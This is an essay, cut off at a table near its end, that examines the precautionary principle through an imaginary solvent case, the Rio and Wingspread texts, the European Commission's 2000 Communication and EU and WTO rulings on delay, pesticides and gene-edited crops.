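# The Precautionary Principle in Regulating Emerging Technologies, and Whether Delay Is Itself a Policy Choice

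## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for activities that might cause serious harm when science has not yet settled whether they do. The milder rules allow a government to act before the harm is proved, and the stricter ones require it to. The idea developed in German environmental law in the 1970s, and lawmakers and campaigners have since extended it to food safety, medicine, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) found no definition that everyone accepts. Supporters point to leaded petrol, mercury and DDT, where regulators had early warnings but acted decades later. Critics answer that everything involves some uncertainty, so such a rule could hold back almost any useful product. The two camps often have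 differently worded versions of the principle in mind.

### A solvent and the ways to be wrong about it

An imaginary case helps to distinguish the terms. A company wants to sell a new solvent for degreasing metal parts. It does not catch fire easily, unlike the older solvent that workshops now use. Rats given high doses of the new solvent developed liver tumours in one study but not in another of similar size. Nobody has data on people. Chemists know that the solvent breaks down very slowly, so whatever leaks into groundwater will stay there for decades. A regulator must decide whether the company may sell it, and under what conditions.

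Suppose the regulator could put figures on the choice. If the solvent is harmless, selling it brings a net benefit of 20 (the units do not matter), mostly from preventing fires. If it causes cancer, selling it brings a net loss of 180. Let p be the probability that it causes cancer. Selling then does better on average than refusing when (1 − p) × 20 is larger than p × 180, which holds for any p below 10%. Decision theorists speak of risk when the regulator knows p, and of uncertainty when she knows what might happen but has no reliable figure for how probable it is. With two rat studies that disagree, one toxicologist may put p at 2%, which favors selling, and another at 30%, which favors refusing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists a worse condition, ignorance, in which nobody can name all the outcomes. For example, the solvent may affect river insects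 in a way that no one has thought to look for.

Cases like this one were common when *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) made the case for precaution in the United States. Tickner cited a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, which found that 71% of some 3,000 high-priority industrial chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. He also cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that an average risk assessment needs at least 50 assumptions, so different scientists can reach very different results for the same chemical.

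The regulator can make two kinds of mistake. A mistaken restriction keeps the solvent off the market although it would have done more good than harm, a loss of 20 in the example. A mistaken permission lets it through although it does more harm than good, a loss of 180. With the evidence fixed, a stricter standard makes mistaken permissions rarer and mistaken restrictions more common. Statisticians distinguish a similar pair of errors, the false positive (finding a link that is not there) and the false negative (missing one that is), but a restriction can be mistaken without a false positive. If the solvent causes a few cancers but saves more lives from fire than it takes, banning it would be a mistake even though the finding that it causes cancer is correct.

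The sum above measured gains and losses against a baseline in which workshops keep using the old solvent. Against a baseline in which the new solvent is already on sale, a ban is a loss of 20 if the solvent is harmless and a gain of 180 if it is not. The difference between the two options is the same either way. But a baseline usually comes with a legal default, which determines who has the burden of proof, that is, who must supply the evidence. The regulator must show danger if the company may sell unless she objects, but the company must show safety if it needs her approval first (lawyers call this prior authorisation). The evidence here is too thin to show either, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

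A third rat study might take two years, and waiting for it can delay either the technology or the rules. If the company has to wait for the results before selling the solvent, the regulator has delayed the technology, and workshops continue to catch fire. If the company sells in the meantime and the regulator holds back any restriction until the results are in, the regulator has delayed the rules, and the solvent continues to seep into groundwater. People who complain of "delay" can mean either. Tickner meant delay of the rules when he wrote that "not acting is a decision", though critics of precaution can make the same remark about delay of the technology.

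### From Vorsorge to Wingspread

German lawmakers developed the idea while preparing legislation on air pollution. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Bourguignon also translates as "foresight principle". The Federal Immission Control Act dates from 15 March 1974. According to *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*, a database entry from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), the Act's purpose is to protect people, animals and plants against harmful environmental effects and to prevent those effects from arising. The agency's *Precautionary principle* cites section 5 of the Act, which requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. In 1986 the federal government published guidelines on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries*,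 these distinguished identifiable risks from risks that nobody had yet proved, and authorities who followed the principle would have to act on both. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* describes the motive as a belief that further delay in making rules would in the end be worst for society and nature.

The UN General Assembly adopted strong language early, passing the *World Charter for Nature* (1982) on 28 October 1982 with 111 votes in favour, one against and 18 abstentions. The charter's eleventh paragraph sets stricter requirements for greater risks. An activity that may disturb nature must be assessed beforehand. If it is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents "shall demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature", which does not require them to show that it is safe. If people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects of such an activity,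 it "should not proceed". The solvent would fail this test today, since nobody fully understands its effects. Activities likely to do irreversible damage are to be avoided altogether.

Governments around the North Sea continued to revise the wording, and Bourguignon compares two of their declarations. In 1987 ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The 1990 promise covered only substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things. The ministers asked for less evidence of the link than in 1987 because they already knew a good deal about these substances.

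The two texts that later writers quote most came after this. In June 1992 a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its Principle 15 became the model for the climate convention of the same year and several other treaties. In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a statement that reflected their belief that existing regulation had failed. The meeting was private and had no power to bind anyone.

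### Rio and Wingspread, clause by clause

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to act | "States according to their capabilities" | companies, governments, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| What they protect | the environment | human health or the environment |
| How bad the threat must be | "serious or irreversible damage" | "harm", with no minimum |
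| State of the evidence | "lack of full scientific certainty" | some causal links "not fully established scientifically" |
| What follows | nobody may use the uncertainty "as a reason for postponing" measures | "precautionary measures should be taken" |
| Limit on cost | measures must be "cost-effective" | none |
| Burden of proof | no provision | on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" |
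| Procedure | no provision | open, informed and democratic, with the affected parties and all alternatives, "including no action" |

Most of the disagreement comes from the row on what follows. At Rio, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing precautions, but they did not commit to any particular action. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, conclude that someone who takes no precautions still fully complies, provided that they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their defence. A regulator who takes no action on the solvent because she has no money for inspections has complied with the sentence about uncertainty. Principle 15 does open with a broader promise that states shall widely apply "the precautionary approach", but its only explanation of that approach is the sentence about uncertainty.

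The word "cost-effective" is also less restrictive than it looks, at least as an economist would read it. In Bourguignon's glossary, cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's costs with its benefits, while cost-effectiveness analysis looks for the cheapest way to reach a level of risk that politicians have already chosen. Read this way, the word narrows the choice of measures but leaves open whether the goal is worth its cost. The diplomats at Rio may not have had this distinction in mind, and a government that wants to do little can read the word as "cheap".

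The Wingspread participants asked for measures outright and moved the burden of proof to a technology's proponents. The fact sheet that Raffensperger and colleagues printed with the statement would require proponents to show that the technology was "safe or necessary and that no better alternatives were available". The word "necessary" leaves the solvent company some room, since it can cite the fires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty. The usual proposal is proof up to some threshold, whose level is then open to argument, but the Wingspread text doesn't include one.

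Turner and Hartzell also complain that the passive phrase "measures should be taken" leaves open who must take them and who must pay, when even abstaining from an activity has a cost. The statement covers both human health and the environment, but the participants did not rank one above the other. That leaves the case of the solvent unresolved, because using it makes workers safer from fire but puts groundwater at risk.

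### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) analyzed the many formulations of the precautionary principle to find what they share. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, summarizes the result as a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge and a proposed remedy. The general form is that if an activity threatens harm at least as bad as H, and the evidence for the threat is at least as strong as E, then remedy R is in order. Specifying H, E and R gives a particular version of the principle.

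Rio and Wingspread set H, the level of harm, differently. Rio sets it at serious or irreversible damage, and decades of polluted groundwater probably qualify. Wingspread sets it at any harm, which makes it hard to say what does not qualify. Turner and Hartzell ask, for example, whether using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden would count.

E is the most troublesome of the three. At its lowest setting, a harm counts if nobody can rule it out. Manson objected that nobody can rule out disaster from the precaution either, so the rule would also require us to avoid the precaution. Turner and Hartzell raise the opposite worry, that if E is set too high, the principle no longer applies where the science is unsettled, which is the situation it was meant for. In the solvent case, the single positive rat study would be enough if the regulator's statute requires only some preliminary evidence,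 but not if it requires cancer to be more probable than not.

R need not be a ban, though people often assume that precaution means one. The regulator could refuse the solvent, but she could also require sealed vats to make a leak less likely, cap the quantity on sale to make any leak smaller, or have the company pay in advance into a fund for cleaning wells. Tickner's favourite example, the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, is milder than any of these. It requires firms that use large amounts of some 900 chemicals to look regularly for alternatives, but not to adopt them. According to his figures in Raffensperger and colleagues, companies in the state cut their toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and their use of toxic chemicals by 20% between 1990 and 1995. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison state, so other rules and ordinary industrial change may account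 for part of the fall. They do at least show that a precautionary law can operate without stopping production.

Weak and strong versions differ in how they set these parts and in whether they use "may" or "must". Under a weak version, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, while under a strong version the activity must stay restricted until its proponent shows that it is safe. Bourguignon places a median version between them, in which uncertainty justifies action even if nobody has fully established the causal link. Rio is weak on this scale. Wingspread is strong in its burden of proof, but its remedy is somewhat weaker than its reputation suggests because it contains no ban. The World Charter's "should not proceed" is a stronger remedy.

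Steel reports a common complaint that both strong and weak versions of the principle are useless: strong versions forbid everything, including the precautions, and weak ones are true but trivial, because no reasonable person would insist on complete certainty before taking care. But regulators have insisted on something close to it, so even the weak version can count against some regulatory proposals. Frederick Kirschenmann, a contributor to Raffensperger and colleagues, described a rule that the US Department of Agriculture proposed for organic farming. A farmer could apply a highly soluble mined nitrogen and would have to stop or change the practice only after nitrate in a neighbouring well had risen over two or more crop years, so the proof required was the pollution itself.

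### Choosing, arguing and weighing evidence

So far the principle has been treated as a decision rule, which selects an option given the facts about the solvent. David Resnik's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is one such rule. It says to take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Another is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rio is disappointing as a decision rule, for the reason Turner and Hartzell give.

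But one can also read Rio as a rule that limits the reasons people may offer when choosing an option, without telling them which option to choose. Suppose the company's lawyer writes that the rat studies conflict and that the regulator should therefore wait. She must disregard that argument. If he writes instead that sealed vats would cost more than they could ever save, she must answer him. This modest rule can be sound even if a lazy regulator could find another excuse, just as rules of evidence can be sound without guaranteeing the right verdict. The encyclopedia cites Steel's argument that such a rule also counts against decision procedures, including cost-benefit analysis, that work poorly when the probabilities are unknown.

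Others hold that the principle is about how much evidence to require, and which error to fear more, when deciding whether a product is safe. Toxicologists already do something similar. They take the exposure that laboratory animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to allow for uncertainty about how the results apply to people. If rats tolerated 50 milligrams of a solvent per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5. John Harris and Søren Holm (2002) object to giving evidence of danger extra weight, arguing that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will end up with false beliefs and worse science. Stephen John (2010) replies that regulatory science has a different aim from ordinary science, because a regulator has to decide how to treat the solvent and cannot suspend judgement as a researcher seeking the truth can. I think this reply works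 only as long as everyone remembers that the factor of 100 is a margin of safety, not a finding about the solvent, and should be replaced when better data arrive.

### Three instructions for one solvent

The regulator with the two rat studies might apply any of three standards: a demand for proof of harm, the Rio text or the Wingspread text.

If the law requires proof of harm, the company can sell the solvent. One positive study and one negative study don't prove harm, so the regulator can neither ban the solvent nor require sealed vats. She can commission more research, but the solvent stays on the market in the meantime. Because it lingers in groundwater, a finding of harm ten years from now would come too late to protect the wells. This law minimizes mistaken restrictions but accepts that some harmful products will be allowed.

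Under Rio, she first asks whether the damage would be serious or irreversible, and damage to the groundwater meets that test. It is less clear that the workers' cancers do, because Principle 15 is about the environment. She may not use the conflict between studies as a reason to postpone sealed vats. If the vats are a cheap way to keep the solvent out of the ground, she would naturally allow sale with vats and monitoring. The text doesn't require a ban, but it allows one if that turns out to be the cost-effective measure. She could also do nothing, as long as her reason is not uncertainty.

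Under the Wingspread Statement, the tumours and the groundwater both count from the start, and measures should follow. The company must now make the case for the solvent. It might pay for the third study, or show that the solvent is needed to prevent fires and that no water-based cleaner would do the job. Until it succeeds, the solvent remains restricted, most likely off the market, and the workshops remain at risk of fire. Workers and the households that drink from nearby wells have a right to take part in the decision.

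Now suppose that there are no rat studies and nobody has tested the solvent at all. A company that doesn't have to prove anything has good reason not to test its product, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. Demanding proof of harm therefore leaves the solvent on sale and untested. Rio helps little, because without any study the regulator can hardly show a threat of serious damage. Wingspread may not help much either, because its duties also begin only when an activity "raises threats of harm", and someone must decide what counts as a threat when there are no data. Prior authorisation closes that gap by requiring every product to pass a test, whether or not anyone suspects it of harm, as drug laws do. The drafters at both meetings left open how much evidence should trigger precaution and how far the response may then go. The European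 Commission addressed these questions for EU law in a Communication of 2000.

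## How European Union law applies the principle

The EU's treaties name the precautionary principle but do not define it. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union commits environmental policy to a high level of protection and bases it on the precautionary principle, along with prevention, repairing damage at its source and making the polluter pay. Governments agreed this wording at Maastricht in 1992, the year of the Rio conference. Article 191(3), which gets less attention, requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action", so the treaty already recognises that inaction can have costs.

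Food law is more specific. Article 7 of the General Food Law, a 2002 regulation, applies when authorities have assessed the available information and found a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty persists. They may then adopt provisional measures while they wait for a fuller risk assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary. Authorities must also review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the risk and the kind of research needed to resolve the uncertainty. The word "may" makes the measures optional, so an authority that identifies a possible harm and does nothing has not broken Article 7.

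Judges had extended the idea to human health before that regulation existed. In March 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists suspected of causing a fatal brain disease in people. The United Kingdom sued, but in 1998 the Court of Justice ruled against it, holding that the institutions may protect health without waiting until "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The judges cited the treaty article on the environment, which lists human health among its aims.

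### The Commission's procedure

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. National ministers had asked for guidelines in April 1999, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism. The Commission described the document as guidance that did not change the law.

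To follow the procedure, the regulator with the imaginary solvent first identifies the possible harm, here liver cancer and polluted groundwater. She then commissions a scientific evaluation, as complete as the data allow. Scientists identify what the solvent might do (hazard identification), determine how the effect grows with the dose (hazard characterisation), estimate how much reaches workers and wells (appraisal of exposure), and combine these findings to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is (risk characterisation). With two rat studies that disagree and no data on people, they will get stuck at hazard characterisation.

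The Commission then wants them to state the uncertainty at each stage and describe the assumptions they used to fill the gaps. It also asks decision-makers to consider a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible and reputable. If the toxicologist who puts the probability of cancer at 30% is in the minority, the regulator cannot simply go with the majority.

The Commission distinguishes the caution scientists use when assessing risk from the precautionary principle. It calls the scientists' caution a prudential approach, as when toxicologists divide a tolerated dose by 100. Officials and politicians apply the precautionary principle afterwards, when they decide what to do. The distinction matters because, according to an annex to the Communication, worst-case assumptions that accumulate in an assessment exaggerate the real risk. A minister who mistakes such an estimate for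 a neutral one and adds her own safety margin counts the same caution twice.

The regulator must then decide whether to act, which the Commission treats as a political decision because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. She might ban the solvent, fund the third rat study, or warn the public. She may also decide to do nothing, which the Commission calls "a response in its own right". But it asks her to consider what could happen if she does not act, and to decide as openly as possible whether to wait for new data. As at Rio, she may not use the lack of proof to justify inaction, but here waiting is also a choice she has to make and explain.

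If a regulator acts, the measure has to pass five tests that apply to all risk regulation in the EU. The Commission insists that uncertainty does not exempt a measure from them.

The first test is proportionality. Since nobody knows the size of the risk, the Commission compares the measure with the level of protection that politicians have chosen. A government that chooses a very high level can therefore justify a very strict measure. But the Commission says a measure "must not aim at zero risk", which rarely exists, and the regulator must consider milder measures that would protect people equally well. If sealed vats would keep a solvent out of the ground as reliably as a ban, the ban is disproportionate. The regulator must also consider distant effects, because the Commission points out that people can reduce a risk carried into the future only at the time of exposure, which is too late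 once the solvent has reached the aquifer.

Non-discrimination means that a regulator treats comparable products alike, wherever they come from. Consistency means that a measure should be similar in kind and scope to those already in force in comparable fields where the data are complete. For example, if the law allows a degreasing agent that causes cancer at a known rate to be used in sealed vats, it would be hard to justify a total ban on another that is only suspected of causing cancer.

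The fourth test compares the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in both the short and the long term. The Commission wants an economic analysis where one is feasible, but it also counts public acceptance and gives health more weight than money. It asks for a comparison of the "most likely" consequences, which, taken literally, would overlook the kind of harm for which people want precaution. Both toxicologists in the solvent case think the solvent is probably harmless, so the most likely consequence of selling it is a gain of 20. Yet if the probability of cancer is 30%, selling it brings an average loss of 40, because the harm from cancer would far exceed the gain. The Commission probably did not mean the phrase literally, since it also requires an overall advantage in reducing risk.

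Finally, the measure must be open to review. The Commission ties its duration to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, so a restriction stays in place as long as the data are inadequate and society considers the risk too high. This follows the Commission's reading of the World Trade Organization (WTO) SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Article 5.7 lets a government restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The government must base the restriction on the information it has, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. WTO judges have held that a measure violates the article if it fails any of these conditions.

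A restriction that lasts until the science is settled can last forever if nobody does the research. The Commission recognized this risk and wrote that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays in getting results, but it did not say who would enforce this. A fixed expiry date would prevent an indefinite restriction, but a company could wait it out without testing anything.

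### Who has to prove what

The EU requires prior authorisation for medicines, pesticides and food additives, among other products, which the European Commission describes as one way of applying the precautionary principle. Legislators have decided in advance to treat these whole classes of products as hazardous until a company shows otherwise, and until then officials may not approve a product except for testing. Who has the burden of proof largely determines whether anybody does the research. Under this system, the company pays for it because it cannot sell the product otherwise.

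When a product can be sold without prior approval, consumers, citizens or public authorities have to show that it is dangerous. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets companies sell most AI systems without a regulator's approval. An authority that takes a precautionary measure against any of these products may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but the Commission says that this "cannot be made a general rule" and wants the decision made case by case. The Wingspread participants had wanted producers to bear the burden as a general rule.

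The burden of proof can also shift after a product is approved. To get approval for a pesticide, a company must prove that it is safe. If the Commission later wants to restrict the pesticide, it must show that something has changed, for example that new studies undermine the original finding of safety, but it does not have to prove harm. Once the Commission has cast enough doubt on the original finding, the company must address that doubt.

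### What judges ask of the evidence

Companies and governments that lose under this procedure can go to court, but EU judges don't redo the science. Where the institutions have wide discretion, the judges look for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a decision that clearly exceeds the limits of that discretion. The court now called the General Court explained how this standard applies to precautionary measures in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (case T-13/99).

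For decades, farmers had given pigs and poultry small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In December 1998, the Council of national ministers withdrew permission for four of these drugs, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, and that related antibiotics would then stop working in hospitals. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had looked at evidence from Denmark and found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer argued that the Council had based the ban on a guess.

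The court upheld the ban in September 2002, but it agreed with Pfizer that a measure may not rest on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture unsupported by scientific evidence. The institutions also may not require zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. They may act when the available data adequately support the existence of a risk, even if its reality and extent remain unproven. The Council had such data, including an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The Council could depart from its committee's opinion as long as it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

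So the minimum evidence required, called E in the general form of the principle, lies between a guess and a proof. The court gave no figure, and it would be hard to give one. The two rat studies on the solvent would probably be enough, since one of them found tumours, but an unstudied worry about river insects would not be.

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant, including its nectar and pollen. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that some uses posed high risks to bees, and it lacked the data to assess others fully. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued. On 17 May 2018, in Bayer CropScience v Commission (case T-429/13), the General Court upheld the restrictions. It held that new knowledge had undermined the earlier finding that the products were safe, and that the Commission did not have to wait until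 EFSA had filled every gap. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

In BASF Agro v Commission (case T-584/13), decided the same day, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, as its own Communication requires. The Commission had described the Communication as only guidance in 2000, but the court held the Commission to it. The court treated the examination as part of proportionality, since no one can judge whether a measure goes too far without knowing its effects.

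The duty is light. According to the Bayer ruling, the Commission only has to acquaint itself with the good and bad effects, economic and otherwise, of acting and of not acting. It does not have to put precise figures on them if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A fairly short document might therefore have saved the fipronil restrictions, and their annulment is little evidence of whether fipronil harms bees. Still, the Commission cannot justify a restriction by pointing only to the danger it prevents.

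### When a single country bans a product

National governments find it harder to defend precautionary bans in court, because a national ban interferes with trade between member states. The Netherlands prohibited adding vitamins and minerals to food unless the population needed them in its diet, and Denmark had a similar rule. The Court of Justice ruled against Denmark in 2003 and the Netherlands in 2004. Too much of some vitamins can be harmful, and the judges accepted that a state may act on such a concern despite scientific uncertainty. But the state must first identify the possible harm of each nutrient and assess it comprehensively with the best available data, and it cannot treat a lack of nutritional need as evidence of harm.

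Fidenato (Case C-111/16) concerned MON 810, a maize genetically modified to produce an insecticide, which the EU had already assessed and authorised. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against the maize, citing new Italian studies. The Commission took none, and in July Italy banned the maize by decree. EFSA later found nothing in the studies to change its view. Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers planted the maize despite the ban and faced criminal prosecution.

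The Court ruled in September 2017 that Italy could not rely on the precautionary principle alone, because the EU's regulation on genetically modified food allows emergency measures only where a product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk. Article 7 of the General Food Law, which covers all food, sets a much lower threshold. The Court explained that genetically modified food goes through a full scientific assessment before anyone may sell it. The EU therefore applies precaution before authorisation, and a government that wants to challenge the decision afterwards needs stronger evidence.

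The higher threshold is sensible if the first assessment was thorough, but if that assessment overlooked something, the mistake stands until the new evidence is more than worrying. Since 2015 a directive has let member states ban growing genetically modified crops for other reasons, such as land use or farm policy, so Italy could achieve much the same result without claiming that the maize is dangerous.

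### Delay before the courts

All these disputes concerned a measure that somebody had taken. In two others, the complaint was that the authorities had not decided anything.

Sweden v Commission (case T-521/14) concerned a delay in writing rules on endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect sprays, restricted active substances with this property and required the Commission to write, by 13 December 2013, the scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission missed the deadline. Its draft criteria had drawn criticism that summer, and it said it first needed to assess the impact of the different options. Sweden sued, with the support of the Parliament, the Council and several other governments.

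In December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully. The regulation imposed a clear duty with a deadline and did not make that duty depend on an impact assessment. The provisional criteria in force in the meantime did not excuse the Commission. It adopted the final criteria in September 2017, almost four years late, and they took effect in 2018.

The court's two rulings are consistent, even though it annulled the fipronil restrictions because there was no assessment and refused to accept an assessment as an excuse for delay on endocrine disruptors. The Commission was choosing whether to restrict fipronil, so it had to consider both acting and not acting, whereas legislators had already decided that it must act on endocrine disruptors and it was putting that off. The judges in the Swedish case relied on the legal deadline and did not need the precautionary principle.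 Where a law sets no deadline, it is much harder to show in court that a regulator has waited too long.

The other dispute was about delays in approving genetically modified crops. In June 1999 five EU governments declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing the crops. No law suspended the approval procedure, and companies could still apply, but their applications never completed it. Argentina, Canada and the United States complained to the WTO. The European side denied that there was a moratorium and argued that scientific uncertainty justified the time taken.

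In its September 2006 report in EC–Biotech, the panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although no law had established it. The panel held that the moratorium broke the SPS Agreement's requirement that governments complete approval procedures without "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. Six member states had banned crops already approved by the EU, and the panel ruled that these bans lacked a proper risk assessment. Because the EU's own committees had assessed the crops, the states could not claim under Article 5.7 that the evidence was insufficient.

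The panel accepted that regulators may be cautious and may take the time they need to assess a product. But it reasoned that scarce or changing evidence does not in itself entitle them to put off a decision, because they can reflect the uncertainty in what they decide. They can refuse the product, approve it for a limited time or attach conditions. If a perceived need for caution were enough to justify waiting, the duty to avoid undue delay would mean nothing. The panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe, or whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, as the Commission had claimed in 2000.

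This is compatible with the Commission's view that doing nothing can be a proper response. A regulator who refuses the solvent and explains why has made a decision that the company can challenge, and a court can read her reasons. If she never decides on the application, the effect on the workshops is the same, but the company can challenge only the delay. The panel's remedy was weak, however. The moratorium had ended before the panel reported, so the panel asked for no change to it, and the companies got no compensation for the lost years. How much farmers and consumers lost in those years is a separate and disputed question.

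### Gene-edited crops

A 2001 EU directive requires authorisation before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment, but it exempts plants obtained by mutagenesis, which means causing mutations in a plant's own DNA. When legislators wrote the exemption, breeders used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then selected the plants they wanted. Later gene-editing methods can change DNA at a chosen place, which raised the question of whether the directive's requirements applied to them.

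In France, a farmers' union called the Confédération paysanne and several other groups argued that the exemption should not cover the new methods. The Court of Justice agreed with them on 25 July 2018, in Case C-528/16. It held that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safe use. The newer methods had no such record, their risks might resemble those of older genetic engineering, and they could produce new varieties much faster. The judges thought that exempting them would go against the precautionary principle, on which the directive is based.

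Many plant scientists found the result perverse, because a breeder who irradiates seeds and alters DNA in hundreds of unknown places needs no authorisation, while one who makes a single known change must go through the whole procedure. The Court's best defence is that it was comparing track records, and there are decades of experience with irradiated crops. But a known change to a familiar plant is also evidence about how the plant will behave, and the directive gave the Court little room to consider it.

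The legislators changed the rules slowly. The Council asked for a study in 2019. The Commission published the study in April 2021, concluding that the old requirements could be disproportionate for some edited plants, and proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the law on 17 June 2026. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

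The law, Regulation 2026/1388, entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. The Commission must still write the detailed rules on how breeders submit applications, and it took comments on these until 28 September 2026. If this schedule holds, the new system will start almost exactly ten years after the Court's ruling.

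The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) promises "a precautionary and science-based approach" and divides edited plants into two categories. It covers only plants with changes to their own DNA or with DNA from species that breeders could already cross with them. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. So do edited animals, fungi and microorganisms, because scientists know less about them.

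Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The law limits the size of some changes, the number of changes in each protein-coding gene, and the total number in the plant. The total allowed rises with the number of genome copies the plant carries, so wheat, which has six, may have more changes than barley, which has two. An authority checks these criteria before the plant goes into a field or on sale. If the plant meets them, the law treats it as a conventional plant. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

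The authority's check on a category 1 plant is a kind of prior approval. The old rules required the breeder to show that the plant was safe, but she now has to show that it is equivalent to a conventionally bred plant, which nobody would have tested. The legislators chose conventional breeding as the baseline, and they accept whatever risks come with it.

Edited plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* traces these exceptions to a request from Parliament. The first is understandable, because farmers may spray more on a tolerant crop and weeds may become resistant. But the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that this can happen whatever the breeding method, and a conventionally bred tolerant crop needs no GMO authorisation. The Commission's own test of non-discrimination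 requires similar cases to be treated alike, so the exception is hard to defend except as a compromise.

Opponents have challenged the law in court. On 2 September 2026 the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a challenge (Teraz.sk, *Premiér*, 2026). BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, welcomed it and urged Austria to join, calling the law a breach of the precautionary principle and of consumers' freedom to choose. Eight companies and four farming associations brought a second action, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, from the campaign site GMWatch, lists the Slovak case as C-1034/26. It also lists T-622/26, brought by the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others, which is probably the companies' action. Neither court had ruled by early October 2026, and an action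 for annulment does not by itself suspend a law.

Gerd Winter, the lawyer who drafted the companies' claim, told taz that counting changes is misleading, because a small change in DNA can have a large effect on the plant. That is true, but the legislators can answer that it is also true of natural mutations and conventional breeding, which nobody proposes to regulate in this way. Winter's point counts against the law only if editing makes dangerous small changes more likely than conventional breeding does, for instance because breeders can use it to aim for effects that chance would rarely produce.

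He also objects that pollen from category 1 plants will reach farms that want to remain free of genetic engineering, which could lose contracts or certificates. The law partly addresses this. According to The Brussels Times, organic farmers may not use edited plants, but technically unavoidable traces will not put them in breach. A customer whose contract allows no traces may still refuse the crop.

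The challengers will probably struggle to win on the precautionary principle. EU judges have mostly used it to decide whether the institutions may restrict something, and they leave the institutions wide discretion. Here the challengers want them to hold that the principle required a restriction that the legislators chose to relax. Judges struck down the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had not assessed their impact, but the Commission published an impact assessment with this proposal. The 2018 ruling is also of limited help to the challengers because it interpreted the 2001 directive, which legislators can change.

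### Fifteen applications compared

These cases might suggest that the EU applies the principle strictly to some products and loosely to others. Garnett and Parsons (2017) investigated this in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found it in 40 directives, 32 regulations and 41 decisions. In 48 of the 72 directives and regulations, the phrase appeared only in the introductory recitals, which explain a law's purpose. They also found 109 judgments that used the phrase, and narrowed these to 35 disputes between member states and the EU.

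From this material they selected fifteen cases: four directives, four regulations, three decisions by the Council or the Commission, and four judgments. For each one they asked how severe the feared harm was, how much evidence the authorities required, and what measure followed, including any provision for review. They then placed each case on a scale from weak applications of the principle, which require firm evidence of harm, to strong ones, which require little.

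| What they rated | Weak | In between | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
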